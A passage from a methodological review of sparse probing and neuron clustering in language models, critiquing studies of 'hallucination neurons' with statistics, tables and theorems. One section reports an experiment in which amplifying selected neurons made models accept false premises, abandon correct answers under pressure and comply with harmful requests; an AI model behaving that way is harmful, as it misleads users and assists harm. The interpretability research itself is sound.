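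Cavus and colleagues report better detection on TriviaQA and BioASQ than the original study by Gao and colleagues, but they compare their own AUC minus 0.5 with the original study's gain in accuracy over random neurons. Accuracies are easier to compare, although the test sets differed. Cavus and colleagues' Gemma probe, trained on TriviaQA, had a balanced accuracy of 71% on TriviaQA, 78% on BioASQ and 65% on NQ-Open. Gao and colleagues had reported 77%, 71% and 71% for the same model, so detection was about as good as before.

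### Correlated partners and unstable selections

Cavus and colleagues then ran three tests of whether the selected Gemma neurons were unique. For TriviaQA, they used a separate run that had selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | With a partner above 0.7 | Overlap between resamples | Also selected with a squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
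| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

The first test measured how many selected neurons had a partner, meaning an unselected neuron whose scores correlated with theirs above 0.7 in absolute value. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had at least one. The highest correlation for each neuron ranged from 0.61 to 0.97.

Some of this correlation may come from how the scores are calculated. Every neuron's contribution is divided by the length of its layer's whole output, so a small output raises all the scores in that layer together. Cavus and colleagues also give no figure for neurons the probe did not select, so we can't tell whether having a closely correlated partner is typical.

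A neuron that has a correlation of 0.7 with another isn't necessarily a good substitute for it either. In the earlier two-neuron example, with 100 examples and noise of variance 1, an inactive neuron with a correlation of 0.7 would fit better than the active one in only about one sample in 20,000. At 0.97, it would fit better in about one in nine. But if the label depends on a hidden variable and the neurons are equally noisy copies of it, they are interchangeable even at 0.7. This case seems more realistic for something as broad as hallucination.

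The second test refitted the probe on five bootstrap resamples, which are random samples of the training examples drawn with replacement. An overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten means that they share about six neurons. This is far above chance, since two random sets of ten from 348,160 would almost never share even one. But a researcher who collected new data could easily get a list with four different neurons.

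Cavus and colleagues treat an overlap below 0.7 as a warning sign, which is very strict for small sets. If two sets of four neurons differ by one neuron, their overlap is only 0.6. Five resamples give only ten pairs to average, and the pairs aren't independent because each resample appears in four of them.

Low overlap can have causes other than correlation. Suppose that six strong neurons enter every fit and the other four places go to different weak neurons each time. The overlap is then 0.43, even if no two neurons are correlated. Now suppose that there are ten clusters of two, and that every fit selects one neuron from each cluster, with one of the two selected in three-quarters of fits. The overlap averages about 0.47, although the selected clusters never change. This is the vote-splitting that Faletto and Bien describe. Clustering would fix the instability only in the second case, but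 the overlap between neurons isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

In the third test, Cavus and colleagues replaced the absolute-value penalty with a squared one and took the same number of top neurons. Only three of the original 22 appeared on the new lists. They took this disagreement as a sign of correlation, because a squared penalty spreads weight across correlated neurons. The disagreement is probably less specific to correlation than they suggest, since Fan and colleagues found that squared-penalty rankings rarely agreed with those from any other method. With far more neurons than examples, the two penalties can also favour different neurons for other reasons, such as differences in scale.

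The three tests together give good evidence that the selected neurons aren't a unique set. They give much less evidence about the alternatives, because Cavus and colleagues did not cluster the neurons or check whether different fits selected members of the same groups.

### The same signal in different neurons

The selected neurons also changed between datasets. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, an overlap of 0.29. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Gemma's TriviaQA selection and MedGemma's BioASQ selection shared three neurons, including one in layer 16 that was also in Gemma's BioASQ selection.

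Cavus and colleagues report tiny p-values for these overlaps, but they compare against neurons drawn at random from all 348,160. A fairer comparison would use neurons as active or as predictive as the selected ones, since such neurons are more likely to be selected on any dataset.

The probes transferred better than the lists of neurons. A probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ, even though the neurons selected for the two datasets did not overlap. The neurons selected on NQ-Open therefore carried much of the information needed to predict errors on BioASQ. This could happen because the two selections came from the same correlated clusters, or because several unrelated signals predict errors. Measuring the canonical correlation between the two sets on the same examples would help distinguish these explanations. The NQ-Open probe's balanced accuracy on BioASQ was only 54%, so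 it ranked the answers well but its cut-off was in the wrong place.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much weaker transfer when the tasks were less alike. They fitted the same kind of sparse probe to five models with three to eight billion parameters. Their six domains included trivia, legal questions, financial sentiment and detecting flaws in code. The probes had an average AUC of 0.783 on their own domain and 0.563 on another. They concluded that different domains involve different populations of neurons.

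Correlation may also explain poor transfer. Two neurons can be nearly interchangeable on legal questions but behave differently on code. If the probe selected the one that tracks errors only on legal questions, it would transfer badly even if the other tracked them in both domains. Averaging a cluster might help, but only if enough of its neurons stayed informative in the new domain.

Vaddi and Vaddi also refitted each probe with five random seeds. The average overlap over 60 combinations of model, domain and prompting style was 0.467, almost the same as Cavus and colleagues found on TriviaQA. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal, while Cavus and colleagues take it as a warning about localisation. Both can be right, because the overlap is higher than chance would produce but still too low to establish a definitive list of neurons.

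This result also makes it less likely that the instability comes only from small sets, because Vaddi and Vaddi's counts are mostly between 55 and 171 neurons. However, the effect of the seed is unclear. The objective for this kind of probe has no separate local minima, so a solver that ran to completion on the same data should reach essentially the same minimum from any starting point. So either the seeds changed the data, or the solver stopped at different points among nearly equivalent solutions. The second would be more direct evidence of the problem that clustering is meant to solve.

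### What happened when researchers changed the neurons

A list that isn't unique could still contain neurons that affect the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often each model accepted false premises, followed misleading context, gave up correct answers under pressure, or complied with harmful requests. These rates generally rose with the factor, by about 3 percentage points per unit for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. Some curves rose and then fell.

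They compare their detection results with random neurons, but not their main results for these interventions. They also chose the penalty strength partly by how well the model answered TriviaQA questions with the selected neurons suppressed. The selection therefore depended on an intervention as well as on prediction, and it favoured neurons that could be suppressed without greatly reducing the model's accuracy.

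Cavus and colleagues did include random neurons, which they drew from the same layers in matching numbers. They measured accuracy on 500 held-out questions with five seeds:

| Condition | Gemma, TriviaQA | MedGemma, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons | 0.482 | 0.504 |

They used McNemar's test to compare the model's accuracy with the selected neurons set to zero against that of the unchanged model. The test compares how many questions changed from right to wrong with how many changed the other way. The result was p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma, which is evidence that suppression changed accuracy. It doesn't establish their claim that suppressing the selected neurons had a statistically significant effect beyond that of suppressing random neurons.

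Gemma averaged 248 correct answers out of 500 when unchanged, 236 with the selected neurons suppressed, and 241 with random neurons suppressed. Suppressing random neurons therefore caused a drop more than half as large as suppressing the selected ones. The remaining difference is one percentage point, and its standard error would be about 1.4 points even with all 2,500 answers if the two sets of answers were independent. Comparing the same questions in both conditions could make the test more sensitive, but Cavus and colleagues report no such comparison.

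For MedGemma, the accuracy gap between the selected and random neurons was larger, at 2.7 points, but most of it came from the random condition. Compared with the unchanged model, changing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while changing the selected ones lowered it by 0.9. Since arbitrary neurons can shift accuracy this much, the result is weak evidence that the selected neurons have a special role.

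The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. If the neurons caused false answers, we might expect suppressing them to improve accuracy, but it lowered accuracy in both models, and so did doubling them. Refusals also counted as wrong, so a model that replaced its false answers with refusals would have had the same score.

Vaddi and Vaddi found no significant effect. They changed the selected neurons in three models and used 200 questions per domain. Setting the neurons to zero increased the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance instead of factual accuracy. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that many redundant neurons contribute to hallucination, so removing a few makes little difference. The selected neurons may also just track errors without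 helping to produce them.

Cavus and colleagues propose a better control for future work, drawing the comparison neurons from those highly correlated with the selected ones. If suppressing these correlated neurons had the same effect as suppressing the selected ones, the choice of individual neurons would look arbitrary. A much smaller effect would mean that the probe had found something that correlation alone does not explain.

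### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare CRL or CGL with a plain sparse probe on the same language-model activations. Several studies come close:

- Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used a plain Lasso to predict each component of a model from earlier ones. On a benchmark with known circuits, it recovered the connections about as accurately as leading methods that rely on interventions, at a fraction of the computing cost.
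- *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) selects latents with knockoffs, a method that limits the expected share of false discoveries by comparing each feature with a synthetic imitation. It reduces the number of candidates by keeping the most active latents, not by clustering them.
- Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, grouped the neurons of GPT-2 Large and switched off whole groups. But they grouped neurons by how strongly each responded to a single vector representing a concept, which doesn't show whether the neurons are correlated on ordinary text, and they fitted no sparse probe.

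The first of these is the best evidence for the plain Lasso, because the right answer was known. It suggests that correlation doesn't always prevent a Lasso from recovering useful structure. However, Yin and colleagues did not test whether clustering would have improved the result. They also say they don't rely on identifiability theorems, whose assumptions hold only approximately in transformers.

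The indirect evidence supports a limited case for clustering. In language models, lasso often selects neurons that are strongly correlated with other neurons, and its selections change noticeably between fits. A single fit therefore doesn't reliably identify the neurons behind a behaviour. We don't yet know whether a list of clusters would be more stable or closer to the truth. The same question applies to latents in retrained sparse autoencoders.

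Stability would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could cluster the neurons on unlabelled text, then run a plain Lasso, CRL and CGL on the same resamples of the labelled data. They should score the plain Lasso's selections both by neuron and by cluster. If the selected neurons changed across resamples but their clusters did not, vote-splitting would be the likely cause. The test would also need a control that randomly shuffles neurons among the clusters while keeping the cluster sizes fixed, because large clusters can recur in every selection just by being large.

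A stable method can still be consistently wrong, so accuracy needs a separate test. The design Bühlmann and colleagues used for gene data would work here too, with real activations and simulated labels. The neurons that determine the labels should come from large clusters in some simulations and from anywhere in the model in others. On the gene data, clustering helped only in the first case, and nobody knows which case is closer to how a language model represents a concept.

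## Whether members of a selected cluster can be told apart

When CRL or CGL selects a cluster, a researcher can conclude only that at least one member helps to predict the label. Anyone editing the model will want to know which one. For each selected cluster, the software documented in *Select features via the cluster representative lasso (Bühlmann et. al. 2013)* returns a prototype, which is the member most correlated with the label. In the two-neuron example, with a correlation of 0.99 and 100 noisy examples, the prototype would be the wrong neuron about 24% of the time.

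### Estimating the total and the split

Suppose two standardised neurons have correlation ρ, and a researcher fits an ordinary regression to n examples with noise variance 1. The standard errors of the sum and the difference of their coefficients are

SE(β̂₁ + β̂₂) = √(2 / (n(1 + ρ)))

SE(β̂₁ − β̂₂) = √(2 / (n(1 − ρ)))

The sum of the two neurons' coefficients is the pair's total effect, and the difference between the coefficients determines how the neurons split it. The standard error of the difference is 4.4 times as large as that of the sum when the neurons' correlation is 0.9, and 14 times as large when it is 0.99.

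*Minimax Synthesis of Network Mechanisms* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) describes the same pattern in networks. It models a network, such as a citation graph, as a weighted combination of mechanisms, such as communities and hubs, and estimates the weights from that one network. In a simulation with 600 nodes, two of the candidate mechanisms were community structures that agreed on 98.8% of the nodes. The standard error of the split between their weights was 7.8 times that of their total, the same ratio an ordinary regression would give for two predictors with a correlation of about 0.97. Merging the two candidates made the total easy to estimate but could not recover the split.

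A ratio of 7.8 means that estimating the split as precisely as the total takes about 61 times as many examples. That is a large increase, but often feasible. In the two-neuron example, the true coefficients differ by 1, and the standard error of the estimated difference with 2,000 examples is 0.32, so the researcher could usually tell which neuron is active. At a correlation of 0.999, the standard error would be 1, as large as the difference itself, which is too large to tell the neurons apart reliably.

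In a cluster of ten neurons with pairwise correlations of 0.9, 2,000 examples give each coefficient a standard error of about 0.07. That is precise enough to find one active neuron with a coefficient of 1, but not to establish that each of the ten has a coefficient of 0.1. If one neuron is an exact linear combination of the others, the regression can't determine all their coefficients separately, however many examples it uses. The researcher should fit this second regression on new examples, because the examples used to select the cluster tend to exaggerate its effect.

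### Rankings that are faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on ranking collinear features. They start from attributions, which are scores for how much a fitted model relies on each feature, such as the absolute values of a probe's coefficients. They define three properties that a ranking might have:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher attribution in that model.
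- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every fitted model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, without ties.

A collinear group has the Rashomon property if, for any two of its features, some model gives the first a higher attribution and another model gives the second a higher one. No ranking of the features in such a group can be faithful, stable and complete. If model f gives feature j a higher attribution than feature k, and model f′ does the reverse, a complete ranking still has to put one of them first. A stable ranking uses the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to f′ if j comes first and to f if k does.

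When two features play symmetric roles in the data, swapping them inside a fitted model gives an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order. Caraker and colleagues calculate that retraining reverses the order of two such features half the time. They also found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets.

The theorem is correct, but its definition of stability is so strict that a single conflicting model, however rare, rules out a stable ranking. It also defines faithfulness relative to the fitted model, not the true coefficients. In the two-neuron example, a ranking that always puts neuron 1 first would be correct but unfaithful to some fitted probes. The theorem therefore limits how well one ranking can describe many probes, but doesn't prove that the active neuron cannot be identified.

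Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. They train M models, average each feature's attributions, and report a tie when the difference between two averages is small compared with its standard error. Their formula for the number of models is

M = 2.71 σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true average gap between the two attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. This leaves about a 5% chance of getting the order wrong. If the gap is a tenth of σ, it takes 271 models. If the features are truly interchangeable, the gap is zero and the right answer is a tie.

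In the example code, the models all use the same training data and differ only in their random seeds. Averaging them removes the randomness of training but not the error from having a limited sample, so a stable average could still favour the wrong neuron. A Lasso with a unique solution gives the same answer for every seed, so a researcher would have to vary the training examples instead.

### Whether the Lasso keeps one feature per group

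Caraker and colleagues also claim that the Lasso selects exactly one feature from each correlated group, whatever the strength of the correlation. This is not true in general. Suppose two neurons have correlation ρ, the label is x₁ + bx₂ with b between 0 and 1, and data are unlimited. If λ is small enough for the Lasso to select anything, it keeps both neurons whenever

b > λ / (2(1 + ρ))

At ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, any b above 0.053 is enough. If b is 1, the Lasso gives both neurons a coefficient of 0.95.

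Simulations also contradict the claim. Gauraha (2016), in *Stability Feature Selection using Cluster Representative LASSO*, used 100 examples and 15 active features in three groups of five near-copies. Keeping one feature per group would have found three of the 15. The Lasso found nine at the lower noise level and six at the higher, though these figures come from the run that predicted best out of 50.

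Faletto and Bien's proof that the Lasso tends to select one of two copies applies only when the hidden variable's coefficient is slightly larger than the competing visible variable's. They note that when the hidden variable's coefficient is much larger, the two copies could be the best pair of features for prediction, and their result no longer holds. In their simulations, the Lasso often seemed to select more than one copy.

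The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on the claim about the Lasso, since two non-zero coefficients can also change order from one sample to the next. But the number of features that the Lasso keeps from a cluster doesn't reliably indicate how many are active.

### Stability selection and split votes

Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced stability selection in 2010 to make feature selection less dependent on one sample. In a later version by Shah and Samworth, it works like this:

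1. Split the examples at random into two halves.
2. Run the Lasso on each half and record which features it selects.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 100.
4. Keep the features whose share of selections is above a threshold, such as 0.75.

When features are interchangeable, stability selection can pick different ones in different subsamples, so that none is picked often enough to pass the threshold. This may have happened with the hallucination neurons. In Gauraha's simulation, stability selection found none of the 15 active features, but the same procedure run on cluster averages found all 15 with no false positives.

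Faletto and Bien instead count votes for whole clusters and extend stability selection's guarantee to this case. A cluster is defined as unlikely if a Lasso on half the data has probability at most θ of selecting at least one of its members. With a threshold τ above one half, the procedure selects, in expectation, at most θ/(2τ − 1) times as many unlikely clusters as a single such Lasso. For θ = 0.1 and τ = 0.75, that is at most a fifth as many.

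The guarantee holds for any division into clusters, but large clusters are more likely to be selected by chance. If each of 40 irrelevant neurons has an independent 1% chance of selection, the cluster has a 33% chance of containing at least one selected neuron.

Counting clusters solves the problem of split votes, but it does not identify which member matters. One version of the method keeps only the member that the Lasso selected most often. In Faletto and Bien's simulations and on genetic data from 1,058 plants, this generally gave worse predictions and less stable selections than averaging the members.

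Resampling does little to correct a wrong choice between two near-copies. If neuron 2 happens to fit the full sample better than neuron 1, it will usually fit most of the random halves better too, because each pair of halves makes up the full sample. If each fit keeps one neuron, the more frequent choice will be wrong about as often as the choice from a single fit to the full sample. The frequencies are useful mainly for judging how uncertain the choice is.

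*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) reports several interchangeable models instead of choosing one member of a cluster. In a breast cancer dataset, two pairs of genes have correlations of 0.974 and 0.994. Taking one gene from each pair gives four models that make similar predictions, including two that have no genes in common.

One method scores a feature by how well the features selected in each Lasso fit can reproduce it, rather than by how often it is selected. For a single feature, the score is the average share of its variance that the selected features explain. If each fit selects one of two features with a correlation of 0.99, and each is selected half the time, both score 0.99 instead of 0.5. The method needs no clusters and can handle dependence among three or more features. It might also suit sparse-autoencoder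 latents, since some of these change with the random seed while the subspace they span partly recurs.

In one simulated dataset, stability selection chose no features and had a test error of 17.38. Counting selections by cluster led to eight features and an error of 9.20, while the method of Zhang and colleagues chose 12 features and had an error of 0.32. But an inactive near-copy of an active feature also gets a high score, so the alternative models show the uncertainty about which features are active without resolving it. Choosing one feature per cluster is also misleading if several members are active.

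### Methods that look inside a cluster

The sparse-group Lasso, which Simon, Friedman and colleagues introduced in 2013, combines a penalty on groups with a penalty on individual features:

λ₁‖β‖₁ + λ₂ Σᵣ √mᵣ · ‖βᵣ‖

The second term can remove whole clusters, and the first can remove members of the clusters that remain. This works best when the members are only loosely correlated. Suppose a cluster has two neurons with correlation ρ, only one is active, and data are unlimited. The penalty removes the inactive neuron only if

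√2 · λ₂ / λ₁ ≤ (1 − ρ) / ρ

For the method to drop the inactive neuron, λ₂ can be at most 71% of λ₁ at a correlation of 0.5 and at most 8% at 0.9, and it must be less than 1% at 0.99. At the two higher correlations, the method therefore has to behave almost like a plain Lasso.

Hierarchical testing is more cautious. *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (2013) warns that tests of single features are likely to fail when correlations are high. Meinshausen's 2008 method starts instead with a tree of clusters built without the labels. It first tests the hypothesis that all the coefficients are zero. If it rejects that hypothesis, it tests the next smaller groups in the same way, and it continues down each branch until it can't reject. *Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* (2019) points out that the researcher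 doesn't have to choose the group size in advance, because the signal and the correlations determine how small the groups get.

In the six-neuron example, neurons 1, 2 and 4 are active. Neuron 3 is exactly 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, and neurons 4 and 5 have a correlation of 0.9. With 1,000 examples and noise of variance 1, the test can separate neuron 4 from neuron 5 because neuron 4's coefficient is nearly seven standard errors from zero. With 100 examples, the coefficient is only about two standard errors from zero, so the procedure would usually stop at the pair without identifying which neuron is active.

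For the first three neurons, the procedure stops at the group {1, 3}. Neuron 2 alone can't reproduce the signal, so at least one of neurons 1 and 3 must be active. But either could have a coefficient of zero if the other two neurons compensated. The same reasoning shows that at least one of neurons 2 and 3 must be active, but the procedure doesn't report this because {2, 3} is not a group in the tree.

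Geneticists have a similar problem because neighbouring variants are often inherited together. Many report credible sets, which are short lists with a stated probability of containing a variant that affects the trait. SuSiE, a method that Gao Wang, Matthew Stephens and colleagues published in 2020, models the coefficients as the sum of a few effects, each from a single feature. For each effect, it calculates the probability that each feature is its source, then lists the most probable features until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%.

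In the two-neuron example, a typical sample of 100 examples would give neuron 1 a probability of about 73% and neuron 2 about 27%, so the set would contain both. With 1,000 examples, it would typically contain only neuron 1. The set is more informative than a tie because it shrinks as evidence accumulates. But the probabilities depend on the assumption that the signal comes from a few single-feature effects. In the six-neuron example, SuSiE would assign neuron 3 a high probability, because one effect from neuron 3 explains the signal just as well as two effects, one each from neurons 1 and 2.

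With 1,000 examples, the methods would typically report the following:

| Method | Among neurons 1, 2 and 3 | Among neurons 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True active set | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| CRL or CGL | all three | both |
| Sparse-group Lasso | 3, possibly with others | 4, possibly with 5 |
| Hierarchical testing | at least one of 1 and 3 | 4 |
| Credible sets | 3 | 4 |

Hierarchical testing is the only one of these methods that narrows down the first cluster without giving a wrong answer. It looks like the best default for a researcher who needs a reliable statement about individual neurons.

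### Correlation that different text could break

None of these methods asks why the features are correlated. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Accept-Reject Lasso*, distinguish features that are near-copies in any data from features that are correlated only because of how someone assembled the dataset. They try to separate the two like this:

1. Run a Lasso on all the examples.
2. Group features that are linked by correlations above a threshold, such as 0.8.
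3. Sort the examples into subsets that have similar values on the grouped features.
4. Run a Lasso on each subset.
5. If the Lasso selects several members of a group together in enough subsets, add them to the final selection.

The idea is that accidental correlation should weaken within more uniform subsets, so the Lasso can detect each feature's own contribution. The theorem provides little independent support for this idea, because it assumes that the Lasso is more likely to select accidentally correlated features together than to select true near-copies together.

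In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, the method increased the Lasso's recall from 26% to 52%, while precision fell from 58% to 48%. The scoring counted selecting one feature from each group of near-copies as a perfect result, although every member had a non-zero coefficient, so it doesn't measure screening. The method also split the 1,000 examples into 30 subsets of about 33 each, which is very few for a Lasso.

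A researcher studying a language model can collect new text instead of dividing up a small dataset, by searching unlabelled text for passages where two neurons disagree and labelling those. The precision of the split depends on n(1 − ρ), so lowering the correlation from 0.99 to 0.9 improves it as much as collecting ten times as many examples. If the neurons differ on only 1% of passages, a random sample of 2,000 contains about 20 useful ones, while a targeted sample could consist entirely of them. For the "person" and "politician" neurons, these would be passages that name people who aren't politicians. Such passages are unusual, so a probe fitted to them may not describe the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

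Other dependence comes from the model's weights. In a simple feedforward layer, a neuron applies a nonlinear function to w·h + b, where h is the normalised residual stream, w holds the neuron's input weights and b is a constant. Two neurons with the same w and b have identical activations on every text. If their input weights point in clearly different directions, some values of h would give them different activations, though ordinary text may rarely produce those values. Comparing input weights is therefore a quick first check before collecting more text. In Llama-3.1-8B, each feedforward neuron has two sets of input weights, so both need to match.

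A layer's values will always have exact linear dependencies if a researcher records them before the nonlinear function. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer computes 14,336 such values from a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, so at least 10,240 of them are linear combinations of the others on any text. The nonlinear function usually breaks these relationships, which is a good reason to record activations after it.

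Neurons with identical input weights can still have different output weights. No probe could distinguish them by their activations, but they would add different vectors to the residual stream, so removing one could have a different effect from removing the other.

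## Whether a selected cluster is something the model uses

A regression can select a cluster that doesn't help produce the behaviour, either because the label correlates with some other concept or because later layers ignore the information in the cluster.

### A cluster that tracks the topic

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model refuses some requests. Half of the prompts are medical, and the model refuses 80% of those and 20% of the rest, so topic and refusal have a correlation of 0.6. An internal signal that the request is risky triggers the refusals, and medical prompts set it off more often. One cluster of neurons tracks this signal and another tracks medical vocabulary, but nothing involved in refusing depends on the medical cluster.

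If the risk cluster measured the signal perfectly, a regression with enough data would give the medical cluster a coefficient of zero. Suppose the risk cluster's average has a correlation of 0.9 with refusal, and its errors are unrelated to the topic. With every variable standardised, the true coefficients are 0.81 for the risk cluster and 0.16 for the medical one, because the topic helps correct the risk cluster's errors. With 2,000 examples, a coefficient of 0.16 is about 15 standard errors from zero. The medical cluster therefore belongs in the active set, and more prompts of the same kind would make its selection more certain. Clustering can't fix this, since the two clusters have a correlation of 0.54 and are rightly separate.

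Better prompts can remove this confound. If refusals were equally common in both topics, the medical cluster's coefficient would be zero. But the researcher has to suspect that topic is a confound before balancing the prompts, and real confounds can be subtler. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on new prompts, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

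*Beyond Decodability* suggests predicting activations from several labelled concepts at once, then dropping one concept and measuring how much worse the prediction gets. For the medical cluster, refusal would add nothing once the topic was included, which would show that the cluster tracks the topic rather than refusal. The method still only observes the model, so it can't establish that the model uses a concept.

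A model's activations can also contain information that the model doesn't use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials where a model picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer's residual stream recovered the right answer in 73.9% of these trials, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

### Good probes, good rankings and used neurons

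In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) pointed out that a probe's accuracy on the top-ranked neurons depends on the probe as well as the ranking, and that neither is enough to determine whether the model uses those neurons.

They studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in multilingual BERT, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. They ranked neurons in three ways. The first used the weights of a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues had done. The second assumed that activations were Gaussian and repeatedly added the neuron that most improved a Gaussian probe. The third needed no probe, because it scored each neuron by the difference between its class averages. They tried every ranking, along with reversed and random rankings, with both the linear and the Gaussian probe.

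In about half of the combinations, one type of probe was more accurate with a random or reversed ranking than the other type was with its best ranking. The Gaussian probe also memorised more, so its high accuracy was often weak evidence that its ranking was good.

To find out which neurons the model used, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked ones and looked at how the model's word predictions changed. They counted a change as targeted if only the property being studied changed, as when "makes" becomes "made". For Spanish gender in layer 2, setting 50 neurons to zero changed 1% of predictions and produced no targeted changes. Shifting the same 50 neurons towards their averages for the other gender changed 49% of predictions, including targeted changes in 37% of all predictions.

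This table gives the share of targeted changes in layer 12, measured where moving more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons moved in brackets:

| Property | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

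Ranking neurons by class averages usually did worse than the other two rankings in the probing tests, but it was generally the best at finding neurons that changed the output. This may be partly because it keeps near-copies together, so the intervention moves all of them. But the shifts were very large. The top neuron moved by eight times the difference between its class averages, which probably took it far outside its normal range. The results therefore show which neurons can affect the output, but the model may not normally rely on all of them.

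*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks neurons by how much removing each one lowers the probability of the right answer, and separately by how much each one's activation reveals about the label. The two rankings can disagree because the second doesn't involve changing the model.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) does intervene, by copying activations between human-written and AI-written texts, but it measures the effect on the probe's prediction. Across six text generators, its sparse probes selected an average of 58 to 85 of 9,216 neurons. The overlap between fits was 0.67 to 0.76, which makes the selection considerably more stable than it was for the hallucination neurons. But nobody had trained this BERT to detect AI text, so the interventions explain how the probe works, but not what BERT does with those neurons.

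### A theorem for matching variables to concepts

*Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) proves that a group Lasso can find the right variable for each human concept without interventions. The inputs are n examples labelled with d concepts, and d variables that a separate method has learned from unlabelled data. Each concept depends on exactly one learned variable, and the task is to find out which.

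To allow for curved relationships, they expand every learned variable into p features, such as splines, and treat these p features as a group. For each concept, they minimise

(1/n)‖C − Φβ‖² + λ√p · Σⱼ ‖βⱼ‖

where C holds the concept's labels, Φ holds all the features, and βⱼ holds the coefficients of group j. They first rescale each group so that its features are uncorrelated with variance 1, which makes this penalty the same as CGL's. The groups have a different origin, however, since each one holds transformations of a single variable instead of several correlated neurons. An appendix extends the result to blocks of variables.

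The theorem requires that, for some number a > 1, matching features in two groups have a correlation of at most 1/(14a), and other pairs at most 1/(14ap). Every correlation between groups must therefore be below 1/14, or about 0.071. Together, these limits guarantee a restricted eigenvalue condition, which is closely related to the group compatibility constant.

Let σ² be the noise variance and δ the acceptable probability of error, and define

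λ₀ = (2σ/√n) · √(1 + √(8 log(d/δ)/p) + 8 log(d/δ)/p)

c = 1 + 24/(7(a − 1))

If λ is at least 4λ₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ/d, the error in every group's coefficients has length at most cλ√p. The signal condition requires the true group's coefficients to have length greater than 2cλ√p. The estimated coefficients then have length at most cλ√p for every wrong group and more than cλ√p for the right one, so the researcher can choose the group with the longest estimate. Doing this for all d concepts finds every match with probability at least 1 − δ.

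The constants make the conditions hard to meet. For 1,000 standardised variables with p = 1, noise variance 1, δ = 0.05 and a = 2, the correlation limit is 0.036. With 2,000 examples, the coefficient would have to be above 15, and a coefficient of 1 would need about 450,000 examples. The limit also applies to correlations in the sample. With 2,000 examples, the largest of the half-million correlations among 1,000 unrelated Gaussian variables would be about 0.11, which exceeds the limit.

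Fokkema and colleagues found that the method worked much better than this in practice. On artificial data, it kept a low error rate even when the variables were quite strongly correlated. They also used representations from existing learning methods, on an artificial time series with ten underlying variables and on rendered images of 3D objects. Here are the shares of concepts that the linear version matched wrongly, averaged over 50 runs. The last column shows how much of each concept's variance the matched variable explained with 10,000 labels:

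| Data and representation | 10 labels | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Time series, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% | 28% |
| Images, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Images, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48% |

In the second row, every concept was matched to the right variable when there were enough labels, but on average that variable explained only 28% of the concept's variance. For the time series, the researchers derived the "right" matches from correlations on test data, so the benchmark measures agreement with a correlation-based matching.

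The theorem's most important assumption is that the representation is already disentangled, meaning that each learned variable is a transformation of exactly one underlying variable. Ordinary activations may not have this property. Neurons can be polysemantic, a concept can be spread over many neurons, and sparse-autoencoder latents can split one concept or blend two. Clustering doesn't unmix these neurons or latents.

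Ordinary activations can break the other conditions too. Topic and refusal had a correlation of 0.6 in the example, more than eight times the limit, so even perfectly disentangled variables for them would fail the correlation condition. A behaviour may also depend on several clusters, while the theorem allows only one group per concept.

Even if a model met all of the theorem's conditions, the theorem would only locate the variable that encodes a concept. The underlying variables are causal in the sense that they generate the data, like the position of an object in an image. Testing whether later layers use the matching variable in the model requires an intervention.

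### Intervening on a cluster

A causal test for a selected cluster could go like this:

1. Find pairs of prompts that are as similar as possible, where only one prompt in each pair produces the behaviour.
2. Run the model on that prompt, but give every neuron in the cluster the activation it has on the other prompt. Measure the change in the output.
3. Do the same for each member alone and, if the cluster is small, for combinations of members.
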